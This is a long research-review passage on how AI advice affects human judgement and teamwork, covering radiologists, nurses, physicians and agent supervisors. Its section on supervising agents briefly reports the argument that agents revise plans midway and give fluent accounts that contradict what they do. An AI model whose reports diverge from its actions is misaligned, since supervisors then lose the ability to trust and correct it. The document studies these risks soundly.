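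log-odds with AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds without AI)

The odds are the probability that the patient has the condition divided by the probability that they don't. An ideal radiologist would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so radiologists gave their own judgement nearly its full weight and the AI's evidence far too little. In the best-fitting version of the equation, they also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, even though both came from the same X-ray.

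Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 50%. The AI estimates 30% based on the same shadow. Since 30% is above the 10% base rate, a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence will take it as a further sign of disease. Giving both sources full weight would raise the radiologist's estimate to 79%, and using the weights that Agarwal and colleagues found would raise it to 59%. But the radiologist has already taken the shadow into account, so the AI's figure does not justify raising the estimate and may justify lowering it.

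Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the harm by itself, because Agarwal and colleagues show that a person who made only that mistake would still benefit from the advice, just less than they should. Double-counting can make people less accurate. In the 22.5% of readings where the researchers' calculations predicted this, the AI's help did make radiologists less accurate. Agarwal and colleagues didn't preregister this part of the analysis, and it relies on a statistical estimate of what each radiologist had noticed. The finding that radiologists did worse when the AI was unsure comes directly from the experiment and doesn't depend on the equation.

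The low weight the radiologists gave the AI is also harder to excuse than in ChatBench. They saw the AI's probability for every case, read about its performance and studied 50 examples of its output before they started. Only 16% said afterwards that they thought it was inaccurate.

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should read each case, given the AI's prediction, the cost of a radiologist's time and the cost of missing a condition. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the AI should decide almost everything if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. But with ideal radiologists, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone even if a miss cost $10,000, and radiologists with AI would handle the rest. The case for keeping people and AI apart therefore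 depends on mistakes that training might correct.

The experiment is a limited guide to current practice. The AI dates from 2019, and one part of the experiment ran from January to May 2022, according to its public registration, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023). The radiologists read old cases, and no patient's treatment depended on the result. They also received no feedback on outcomes, which might have taught them when to rely on the AI. If a hospital let the AI decide the easy cases, radiologists would know that the remaining ones were harder and might read them differently.

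### Correcting the mistakes

People can underuse an AI for different reasons. Alex Moehring, one of the radiology researchers, described a similar experiment with fact-checkers in an interview (Krass, 2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*). The fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true, and sometimes overruled it even when it was 95%. When the AI was most confident, they did worse than it would have alone. Moehring attributed most of this to their overconfidence in their own information. The radiologists valued their own information about correctly but undervalued the AI's. Fact-checkers would therefore benefit more from seeing their own error rates, and radiologists from learning more about the AI's.

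Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more could still make them less accurate if they kept double-counting. In the example from Kong's model, moving from half to full trust with complete overlap lowers accuracy from 75.6% to 74.9%. Moehring suggests teaching people how to combine probabilities and training AI systems to focus on what people tend to miss.

An AI trained in this way might look worse when tested alone. In Kong's model, an AI with a capability of 0.4 is 67.3% accurate by itself, compared with 69.1% for one with a capability of 0.5. But a person who fully trusts the AI and ignores overlap will reach 79.9% accuracy with the weaker AI if it has no overlap with them, and 74.9% with the stronger AI if it overlaps with them completely.

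## Testing how people perform when the AI is wrong

A team's average can rise even if the AI causes it to fail badly in a few cases. Suppose that nurses assess 100 patients and an expert marks each assessment out of 100. Without AI, the nurses score 80 on every patient. With AI, they score 82 on 99 patients and zero on the last, whose emergency they miss because the AI rates her as low-risk:

average with AI = (99 × 82 + 1 × 0) ÷ 100 = 81.2

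The average has gone up by 1.2 points. Ninety-nine small improvements, which may not have changed anyone's treatment, outweigh one missed emergency.

An evaluator can give the emergency more weight only if the test includes it. If one patient in 100 is like her, a random sample of 100 patients has a 37% chance of containing nobody like her. Evaluators who want to know what happens when the AI is wrong therefore have to seek out such cases or create them.

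Evaluators also have to report results separately for the cases where the AI is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and judging its output. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six written cases, but for half of the physicians, the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average and the others 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points, twice the average difference across all six.

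### Joint activity testing

Joint activity testing is a method for testing people and AI together on cases of rising difficulty, including cases where the AI is wrong. Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and colleagues at Ohio State University's Cognitive Systems Engineering Laboratory have been developing it since 2020. A test has five steps:

1. Choose cases with known outcomes, ranging from routine to very hard.
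2. Vary how good the AI is on them. Testers can pick cases that a real system judged well, poorly and disastrously, or plant errors themselves.
3. Measure how people do on the cases with the AI and without it.
4. Plot performance against the level of challenge.
5. Look for the point where performance collapses.

Ohio State's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, written for potential commercial users, calls the plots Joint Performance Graphs and calls the tendency to collapse "brittleness". The graphs can show speed as well as accuracy, which matters because a team may stay accurate on hard cases only by slowing down.

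The invented results below show the percentage of correct decisions that people make alone and with each of two AI tools.

| Difficulty | People alone | With tool A | With tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (routine) | 90 | 98 | 92 |
| 2 | 85 | 96 | 87 |
| 3 | 80 | 93 | 82 |
| 4 | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| 5 (hardest) | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Average | 77 | 78.4 | 78.4 |

The tools have the same average. Tool A is much more helpful on routine cases but halves the number of the hardest cases that people get right. Tool B never helps much and never does harm. A hospital whose hardest cases are the emergencies would probably want tool B, or would want to switch tool A off for those cases if staff could recognise them in time.

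A case that is hard for an AI may be easy for a person, so testers need to record how well each does alone. They also need to include mediocre AI advice, because they could not find out how accurate an aid must be to help people by testing only excellent and terrible advice. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that an aid that is right less than about 70–75% of the time may leave people worse off than no aid.

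Morey and Rayo say in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that the method should help evaluators anticipate how a team will respond to untested situations. A falling curve gives some warning, but someone who had tested tool A only at levels 1 to 3 would probably have predicted about 90% at level 4, where the true figure is 75%, and would have been further off at level 5. Extrapolation works best when performance declines steadily, so it is less reliable for predicting a sudden collapse, which is the outcome evaluators most need to know about.

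### The experiment with nurses

Most of the laboratory's studies have had 20 to 30 participants. The experiment that Morey, Rayo and Woods published in June 2025 had 462: 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant assessed ten historical intensive-care patients as if monitoring them remotely. For every patient, they saw demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results. They worked under four conditions:

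- without AI
- with an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data
- with both the prediction and the annotations

Participants rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10, according to the three researchers' article in AI Frontiers, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), or from 0 to 10, according to the university's account. Good performance meant high concern for patients who turned out to have an emergency and low concern for those who did not. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

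A loss can exceed 100% because the researchers expressed each change in concern as a percentage of the gap between ratings of emergency and non-emergency patients when participants had no AI. Suppose that participants without AI rated emergencies 7 on average and other patients 4. A misleading prediction that caused a 100% loss would lower concern for an emergency patient by three points, from 7 to 4, which is the average for non-emergency patients. A 120% loss would lower it to 3.4, so the participant would worry less about the emergency than about the typical non-emergency. A 60% gain would raise it from 7 to 8.8. The percentages describe shifts in concern and do not directly measure how many patients would have come to harm.

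The misleading predictions most harmed the judgements that participants could make well alone. Participants without AI easily handled some cases that the algorithm performed poorly on, so people and the algorithm seemed to have complementary strengths. But when participants saw the algorithm's misleading predictions on those cases, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

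Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, helping when the AI was right and harming when it was wrong. Adding them to a prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. In Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo said that the prediction, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". This is stronger evidence against explanations than most of the earlier experiments gave, because the data contradicting the AI was on the same screen. The result may have depended on the design, since the study did not compare the red bar with a less conspicuous display of the same number.

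The three researchers argue that participants weren't being lazy or deliberately leaving the decision to the AI. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones, and the researchers infer that AI changed how participants thought about the patients. The ratings could also have a simpler explanation, which is that participants assessed each patient exactly as before and then moved their rating towards the AI's number.

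These results also show how forgiving an average can be. Take the middle of each range, a 60% gain and a 108% loss, and suppose that every prediction is either as good or as misleading as the extremes. If one prediction in three is misleading,

average change = (2/3 × 60) − (1/3 × 108) = +4%

An AI could reverse participants' judgement of a third of the patients and still improve their average.

TDAI's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) summarises two minimum requirements from Morey, Rayo and Woods for AI in safety-critical settings. Evaluators should test people and AI together, and they should test across strong, mediocre and poor AI performance. In AI Frontiers, the researchers warn that fixing each fault a test reveals can introduce new ones and that no test covers every situation, so staff also need to be able to recognise and recover from unexpected errors.

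### How far the results apply

Ten cases are few, and the number of extremely misleading ones must be smaller still. Rayo cites the number of participants as a reason for high confidence in the findings. More participants give a more precise estimate of how people respond to these ten patients, but they can't show how people would respond to different patients. Ten other patients might have produced a loss of 50% or 150%. This objection weakens the percentages more than the two requirements, because a hospital has reason to test its own tool even if performance collapses only with some patients.

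The participants were also mostly students. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, and the researchers say years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from AI mistakes. But only 12 participants were licensed nurses, so the experiment is weak evidence about qualified staff.

Studies of doctors suggest that experience reduces the harm from wrong AI suggestions but often doesn't prevent it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists chose the right management for 84% of breast-imaging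 cases when the AI estimates were correct and 67% when they were wrong. Wrong estimates sharply reduced the diagnostic accuracy of trainees early in their residency, while the accuracy of advanced trainees remained stable. Less experienced people may also benefit more from AI. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

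Outside medicine, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the United States Military Academy followed wrong advice less than half as often as members of the public. The study compared existing groups, so it can't show that military training caused the difference. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice, which a test that included only AI errors would have missed.

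A more serious objection is that the testers chose the misleading cases, which might be rare in practice. In the mammogram experiment, 12 of the 40 test suggestions were wrong, and Sánchez points out that systems in clinical use are wrong far less often. Field results can look much better. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds, some of which screening had missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76). Radiologists in the trial may well have accepted some of the AI's errors, but the AI did more good than harm on the outcomes measured.

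A stress test estimates how much people's performance drops when the AI is wrong, but an evaluator also needs a separate estimate of how often the AI is wrong. If misleading predictions reach one patient in 10,000, even a total collapse in performance on those cases might be tolerable. The nurses' results are alarming only for a tool that makes such errors often enough to matter, and the experiment doesn't measure how often any hospital's tool makes them.

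Errors may also be harder to catch when they are rare. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research showing that people depend on automation more as it becomes more reliable, though still less than its reliability warrants. Someone who has seen an AI succeed 500 times might therefore check the next answer less carefully than a participant who has already noticed two mistakes in ten cases. Tests with many errors could then underestimate the harm from a rare one. The mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions to allow for this, but that is still little time to learn to trust a system.

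*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes the case that an imperfect AI improves safety by acting as a second check. If a person working in a laboratory spots 80% of hazards and an AI spots 70%, both miss a hazard only

0.20 × 0.30 = 6%

of the time, so the team catches 94%. This multiplication is valid only if the AI's misses don't make the person's misses more likely. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers typically found 71% of the cancers that an AI had missed when they worked alone, but only 39% when they had the AI's prompts. Their miss rate on those cases roughly doubled, from 29% to 61%.

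If the person's miss rate in the laboratory example also doubled, to 40%, whenever the AI missed a hazard, the team would miss 0.40 × 0.30 = 12% of hazards. That is twice as many as the simple calculation predicts but still fewer than the 20% the person would miss alone. The benefit would disappear only if the person missed at least two-thirds of the hazards that the AI missed. A second check can therefore be worthwhile even if it makes people less careful, provided that they act on the hazards it finds. To know whether a team misses fewer hazards than the person would alone, an evaluator has to measure the person's miss rate on the AI's errors.

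### Recovery from AI errors

Since some errors will get through, evaluators can also measure whether people recover. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes a way to do this when an AI becomes worse partway through a task. For each period after the change,

loss = 1 − (performance after the change ÷ performance before it)

If people do better than before in a given period, the loss for that period is zero. The average loss across periods reflects both how far performance falls and how long it stays down. One minus that average is the share of performance that people preserved.

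Liu applied this to an earlier experiment in which 100 people chose chess moves with AI advice. For one group, the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20% after the twentieth trial. In the ten trials before the change, 69.6% of the group's final moves were good. This fell to 20.8% in the next five trials, about the same as the AI's own accuracy, then rose to 32.8% in the last five. These are losses of 70% and 53%, so people preserved about 38% of their earlier performance on average over the ten trials. The quality of the moves they chose before seeing the AI's advice did not drop as much, so harder positions can't explain the result. Among the 48 people whose earlier scores were high enough to analyse individually, only four got back to at least 90% of their previous level. They had only ten trials to recover, so we can't tell whether the others would have caught up.

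Liu compares people's decisions before and after they see wrong advice, whereas in many datasets the AI's errors are scattered among correct answers. In a study of art judgements, accuracy on cases with misleading advice fell from 51% to 34%. Among dermatology professionals with an average of 15.5 years' experience, it fell from 51% to 44%. The tasks differed, so the smaller drop may not be due to expertise.

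People's decisions before they see the AI's advice matter because people may do badly on those cases even without it. In a trip-planning study, misleading advice lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. Final accuracy with that advice ranged from 21% to 72% depending on the task, but accuracy before the advice varied in nearly the same way, so the range mostly reflects the tasks rather than how well people coped with the advice.

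*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measures how often physicians make the same mistakes as an AI when they can't see its suggestions, which provides a baseline without asking doctors to decide twice. Thirteen family physicians handled 260 difficult consultations with simulated patients. The AI made suggestions in all of them but displayed them in only some. When it was wrong, physicians gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. Without the hidden suggestions, an evaluator might have blamed the AI for all of the agreement. The 17-point difference could be due to chance, and overall accuracy was 12 points higher when the AI's suggestions were visible. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

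Evaluators also need to report how people perform when the AI is right. In the art study, people who did better on the misleading cases tended to do worse on the others, presumably because some of them resisted all advice.

Noticing an error is a separate skill that evaluators can test directly. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors. They changed their own ratings about a fifth of the time, whether the AI was right or wrong. *EduPanel* concludes that experts often recognise an error without revising their rating. However, someone who sees that the AI is wrong usually has good reason to keep their own answer. The low rate of revision is more worrying when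 the AI was right and the expert was not.

Training people to judge their own performance more accurately may not help them answer correctly when the AI is wrong. Liu re-analysed a logic experiment in which a tutorial made participants' estimates of their own performance more accurate, but their accuracy on questions with wrong advice hardly changed (−1.4 percentage points, confidence interval −8.9 to +6.0).

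An AI that withholds doubtful predictions could keep some errors from reaching people, but *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding them also carries risks. Clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time alone, 50% with inaccurate predictions, and 55% when the system withheld those predictions. When predictions were withheld, clinicians also became more likely to leave patients who needed treatment untreated, though only if they had not used AI in practice before. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. Evaluators should therefore test what people do when the AI gives no answer, as well as when it gives a wrong one.

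### Cost and use in other fields

Joint activity testing is slow and expensive compared with automated tests of a model, as its developers acknowledge in AI Frontiers. Choosing the cases and analysing the results also takes expertise. The developers are building software and a simplified guide to make earlier testing easier, and they argue that the method is currently the only reliable way to predict how AI will affect people's work. That claim seems too strong, because a field trial such as MASAI measures the effects on real patients. But it also exposes those patients to the AI's errors, so there is a good case for running a simulated test first.

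*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers a cheaper preliminary step, in which specialists rate a design from 1 to 5 on each of 14 rules of thumb. One rule is to show data in context. For example, a marathon runner's low resting heart rate may set off an alarm that makes sense for other patients, but a display of the runner's usual rate would show staff that nothing is wrong. Thirteen practitioners each tried the rules on two technologies, which helped the researchers revise the rules but did not test whether designs that follow them are safer. Rayo told Ohio State that a technology that does well on such rules probably still isn't ready without tests on people.

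By October 2021, the laboratory had used joint activity testing in four domains, according to CSEL's *Joint Activity Testing*. The method's applications include healthcare and intelligence analysis. The developers report that every test revealed significant vulnerabilities, and that organisations used the results to decide whether to accept, reject or invest further in a technology. Independent replications would be more convincing. The studies of radiologists, cadets and teaching experts support the broader claim that AI errors can mislead people, but they do not test the method's distinctive claim that plotting performance against rising challenge can predict where a team will fail.

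Other fields have been slow to test people and AI together. In 2022, the National Academies called for tests of human-AI teams in abnormal situations. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) observed in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testing had focused on the equipment's performance and reliability, not on how it works with its operators. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* found 13 reports on AI agents that met its criteria, but only two evaluated nurses and AI in live work. It recommends that future studies also examine how the whole process responds when the AI fails.

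## How AI changes coordination within teams

Most of the experiments described so far involve one person and one AI. On a hospital ward, several people use the AI and also have to work with each other. An AI that helps each of them individually could still make them worse at working together.

To coordinate care for the patient with slurred speech, a nurse has to notice the change and recognise that it may mean bleeding in the brain. The team then has to adapt, because someone must leave another patient to deal with the emergency. The nurse also has to see the situation from the perspective of the doctor on call, who knows only that the score is low and has no reason to hurry. If the shift ends before the brain scan, the nurse has to hand over to a colleague and explain what has happened, what still needs doing and why.

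### Measuring what a team understands

A shared mental model is team members' common understanding of the task, the tools and each other's roles. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon et al., 2025) divides it into a task model, which covers goals and processes, and a team model, which covers roles and expectations. Situation awareness is knowledge of what is happening now. Its three standard levels are perceiving relevant events, understanding what they mean and anticipating what will happen next (Lou, Lu et al., 2026, *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*). For example, a nurse who knows that slurred speech can signal a stroke has a good mental model, but is not aware of a particular patient's stroke until they hear the patient speak.

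To measure a shared mental model, researchers ask each team member separately to describe the task, then compare the answers. If two nurses agree on who handles eight of ten jobs, their agreement is 80%. They could still both be wrong, for example if they both believe that the AI checks for strokes when it doesn't, so researchers also compare the answers with an expert's. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, point out that specialists can coordinate well with different knowledge as long as they understand those differences, so complete agreement isn't the goal.

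Situation awareness changes from minute to minute, so researchers often measure it by freezing a simulation without warning. They hide the screens and ask each person what is happening, what it means and what will happen next, then check the answers against the simulation's records. If the team includes an AI, they can also ask what the AI is doing. However, the freezes interrupt the work, and the questions may teach people what to watch for.

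Records of communication need no interruption. Researchers can count who told whom what, and when. Someone who offers a colleague information before being asked probably understands what the colleague needs. Researchers can also measure how evenly members take the initiative, as Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) did in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*:

evenness = −Σ(p × log p) ÷ log n

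Here n is the number of members and p is each member's share of the occasions on which someone took the initiative. The result is 1 if all members take the initiative equally often and 0 if one member always does. A three-person team scores 0.58 if one member takes the initiative 80% of the time and the other two 10% each.

Interviewing the AI is a poor substitute for these measures, because a language model can describe a task fluently and then act in ways that contradict its description. *When humans and agents form a collective* (2026) argues that building a feature into an AI doesn't establish that the team has the matching ability. For instance, an agent may store a record of every meeting, but the team has gained a shared memory only if people and the agent use that record in their work.

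### Experiments with an AI member

Some of the best-known early experiments used a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. Nathan McNeese, Nancy Cooke and colleagues at Arizona State University asked three-member teams to photograph targets on the ground. A navigator planned the route, a pilot flew the aircraft and a photographer took the pictures, and all three communicated by text. In results published in 2018, teams with a software pilot did about as well on the overall mission as teams with a novice human pilot, but they processed targets less efficiently. Teams whose pilot was an expert experimenter generally did best. The software predated today's language models, so little can be inferred about current AI from its limits. The experiments are still a useful precedent because they measured how the teams coordinated as well as how they scored on the mission. The mission score alone would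 not have shown the loss of efficiency.

In a more recent experiment, having an expert on the team did not help when the other members believed the expert was an AI. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025), teams of three steered a virtual spacecraft through a series of rings. One member controlled left and right, another up and down, and the third the speed. Each had a different partial view. Ten teams had three novices. The other twelve had two novices and "Alice", a trained experimenter who spoke through a voice changer and whom the researchers introduced as a state-of-the-art AI.

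Although their third member was a novice, the all-human teams passed through significantly more rings than the teams with the AI, Alice. People pressed their controls more often when they flew with Alice, although Alice pressed about as often as a human in the same role. Teams with Alice also spoke less, and their novices had wider pupils and blinked more, which the researchers interpret as signs of stress or mental effort. Trust in Alice rose over three sessions, and by the last one, people rated Alice about as helpful as a human in that role. An evaluator who measured only trust could have concluded that the problem was going away, even though teams with Alice still did worse.

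Qin and colleagues suggest that reduced communication hurt performance, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the all-human teams also did better in rounds where nobody was allowed to speak. They also attribute the gap to the AI's limited ability to adapt and to develop a shared mental model, but Alice, the teammate labeled "AI", was a person. If the label caused the gap, it must have done so by changing how the other two teammates behaved.

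The researchers report that the gap grew as the task became harder. It was not significant for the largest rings but was for the medium and small ones. However, they tested each size separately, so their results do not establish that the gap grew. Each round also began with large rings and ended at the first miss, so teams that missed early never reached the small ones.

The study's design also leaves other explanations open. The researchers ran the all-human teams in one phase and the teams with Alice in another. They excluded 13 of the 23 all-human teams they recruited, mostly because of technical faults, but only one of the 13 teams with Alice. Alice also used an ordinary monitor while the other players wore headsets. In a better test of the label, the same expert would join every team, and the researchers would tell a random half of the teams that the expert was an AI.

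A real AI can also change how people treat each other. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes a study by Nia Nixon and colleagues in which 33 groups of students discussed by text whether to send rescuers after a stranded climber. In 16 groups, one of the three members was a chatbot with the persona of a fellow student. It talked the most and contributed the least new information. From the start of the discussion, the two students working with it were less responsive to each other and reported a weaker sense of belonging and status. Counting only messages would have made the chatbot look like the most valuable member. The study compared these groups with all-student groups, not with groups that had one very talkative student, who might have had the same effect.

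*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) studied an agent that took the initiative across several teams in a large technology company. The agent disrupted unwritten rules about how colleagues worked together, and people had to negotiate what it should be allowed to do.

### Replacing a colleague

These experiments put an AI, or someone posing as one, in a place that a person would otherwise have filled. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), published in Organization Science, tested more directly whether AI can replace a colleague. In 2024, 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one specialist from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts rated the quality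 of each proposal without knowing how it had been produced.

The table shows quality and the change in positive emotions in standard deviations, relative to people who worked alone without AI.

| Who did the work | Quality | Proposals in the top 10% | Change in positive emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 5.8% | 0 |
| Two people | +0.24 | 9.5% | +0.27 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% | +0.46 |
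| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% | +0.64 |

One person with AI did at least as well on average as two people without it. Adding a colleague to a person with AI improved average quality by only 0.02. Pairs with AI did better than pairs without it, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.24). The paper emphasises that pairs with AI produced the most top proposals and attributes this to "unique synergy", but their lead over pairs without AI (p = 0.19) and over individuals with AI (p = 0.06) could also be due to chance.

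Human pairs seemed to be better at judging ideas. Everyone came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI and 20% for a random choice. The researchers suggest that AI tends to affirm what people propose, whereas a colleague may object. Still, the ideas chosen with AI were better on average, because people with AI had better ideas to choose from.

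The experiment is good evidence that AI can replace a colleague's contribution to an early proposal, but it provides much less evidence about the rest of a colleague's job. Most participants did not know each other, and they worked together for a single day. The experiment measured a finished document and people's feelings, not whether a team would notice a problem in production, adapt to it or hand the project over successfully. Feeling enthusiastic after a day with AI also doesn't mean that two departments will cooperate next month. Someone who always works alone with AI may not get to know a colleague whose help they need on a later project.

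In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) gave the AI more freedom. They randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an agent built on GPT-4o, without telling them which. Each pair had 40 minutes in a shared workspace to make advertisements for a think tank's report. The agent could send messages, edit text and choose or generate images. Of the people paired with the agent, 94.5% realised it was an AI.

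People working with an agent produced 50% more ads per worker than people working in pairs, but fewer ads per team. The published totals imply that a person with an agent made just under six ads, while two people together made between seven and eight. The ads made with an agent had better text and worse images, and when the researchers ran about 2,000 ads on the social network X, those from the two kinds of team performed about equally well. The experiment had nobody working alone, so it can't show how much the agent added to a person's output, if anything.

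People in Ju and Aral's study sent 56% more messages to an agent than to a human partner and made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves. A larger share of their messages to the agent concerned the task, and a smaller share was social. Social messages were associated with higher productivity in human pairs, but with lower-quality ads when the partner was an agent. These are only correlations, because the study did not randomly assign how people talked. They still give evaluators reason for caution, since a lack of small talk that might be a bad sign in a human team might be harmless when the partner is an AI.

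### Losing independent views

A group can make better decisions than any of its members because their mistakes partly cancel out. If five doctors each pick the better of two treatments 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote will be right 84% of the time. If all five start following the same AI, which is right 80% of the time, each doctor improves by ten percentage points. But they now make identical mistakes, so the vote is right only 80% of the time. An evaluator who tested the doctors one by one would report a large improvement and miss that the group's decisions had become worse.

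The loss would usually be smaller with real doctors, because their similar training already makes some of their mistakes overlap and they don't always follow AI. But discussion may not restore the missing views. Kotalwar and colleagues cite classic research showing that groups discuss shared information more readily than information only one member has. If everyone arrives with the same AI summary, what one person noticed at the bedside may get even less attention.

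Ju and Aral measured narrowing in their ads. They used a language model to convert each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged these for each kind of team, and calculated

distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between the ad and the average

A distance near zero means that an ad closely resembles the average. Ads made with an agent were on average 0.094 closer to their group's average, a sizeable difference when typical distances were around 0.3. People who delegated more writing to their partner also produced ads closer to the average. Some of the difference may come from wording rather than ideas. Human pairs also left more parts of their ads blank, which could have made their texts look more varied.

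This measure compares ads from many teams, so it shows that a company with hundreds of such teams would get a more uniform set of ads, but not that members of one team came to think alike. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports that AI did not make ideas more uniform, but it measured uniformity by the gap in quality between people's best and worst ideas. Ideas can differ greatly in quality and still be similar, as five ideas for scented packaging might be.

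Another result from Procter & Gamble may be a sign of narrowing. Without AI, research specialists working alone leaned towards technical proposals and commercial specialists towards marketing ones. With AI, both groups' proposals were about equally technical. The researchers see this as breaking down barriers between departments, and it probably helps someone who has to work alone. But the company pairs these specialists because they know different things. If AI leads both to the same balanced proposal, a second specialist has less to add, which might be one reason adding a colleague improved quality so little once people had AI.

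An evaluator can measure narrowing within a team by asking members to write down their answers before discussing them, both with and without AI. The average distance between pairs of members' answers shows how much their views differ. For questions with a right answer, the evaluator can count how often two members make the same mistake. Varying how members get access to the AI also helps. *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (2024) randomly assigned 122 teams to have no AI, one ChatGPT access point for the whole team or one for each member. Evaluators need to report quality alongside variety, since a team's answers can be varied but poor.

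### Supervising several agents

Many people now direct several agents at once, which makes coordination a larger part of their own job. If an agent can work for 20 minutes before it needs attention, and each check takes five minutes, one person can keep at most

(20 + 5) ÷ 5 = 5 agents

busy. Robotics researchers call this number fan-out. If the person also needs three minutes to remember what each agent was doing, the limit falls to (20 + 8) ÷ 8 = 3.5, or three agents in practice. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that agents never need attention at the same time and that the person always notices when one goes wrong.

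AI agents are hard to keep track of because their work changes between checks. Lou and colleagues argue that agents can revise their plans midway, give fluent accounts that are difficult to verify, and behave differently after an update. A supervisor who understood an agent's plan at 10:00 may be wrong about it by 10:30. Lou and colleagues therefore warn that people can share an understanding with an agent and still lose real oversight of it. Their argument is theoretical, but some evidence from workplaces supports it.

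In 2026, Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research studied two research teams and their own use of agents. Members of a machine-learning team often believed they were pursuing the same goal when their priorities differed, and they might not find out until their next meeting. Lindley and colleagues reported that agents increased the amount of code and analysis, which widened the gap between what the team had produced and what any one person understood.

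In a team working with biological data, an agent helped by asking the scientists a series of questions before it began an analysis. One question drew three different answers from three people, revealing a disagreement that they could then discuss. But when work was handed over, colleagues received the code an agent had written and often not the reasoning they needed to continue. Lindley and colleagues had a similar problem in their own shared workspace, where agents consulted written goals first, even when those goals were out of date. The workspace also held transcripts of 186 meetings, and with so much material it was hard to know what an agent was taking into account. They present these small, qualitative studies as illustrations rather than proof.

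Keeping goals current, explaining an agent's work to colleagues and checking its output all take effort that a count of finished tasks leaves out. The nurses who check Sofiya's phone calls do this kind of work. Some of it falls on people outside the team. In *The Organizational AI Gap* (2026), Ethan Mollick writes that executives keep telling him about teams of two or three people who have become vastly more productive with AI and are causing conflict with the legal, marketing and sales departments. The evidence is anecdotal, but an evaluation limited to the small team would miss the effect on other departments.

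The freezing method would work well for testing supervisors. An evaluator could hide the screens and ask the supervisor what each agent is doing, which one has changed its plan and which needs attention first. After a handover, the evaluator could ask the incoming supervisor the same questions. The evaluator could also cancel one of the team's goals partway through and time how long it takes for every person and agent to stop working towards it.

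### Simulated teams

Experiments with real teams are slow and expensive, so some researchers use AI models to simulate the human members. Kotalwar and colleagues ran 1,482 such sessions on 38 problems involving archaeological data. One AI agent working alone scored 0.71 out of 1. It scored 0.69 with a simulated data analyst, 0.68 with a simulated researcher, and 0.63 with both. The larger team exchanged more messages, but useful suggestions were often left out of the final answer.

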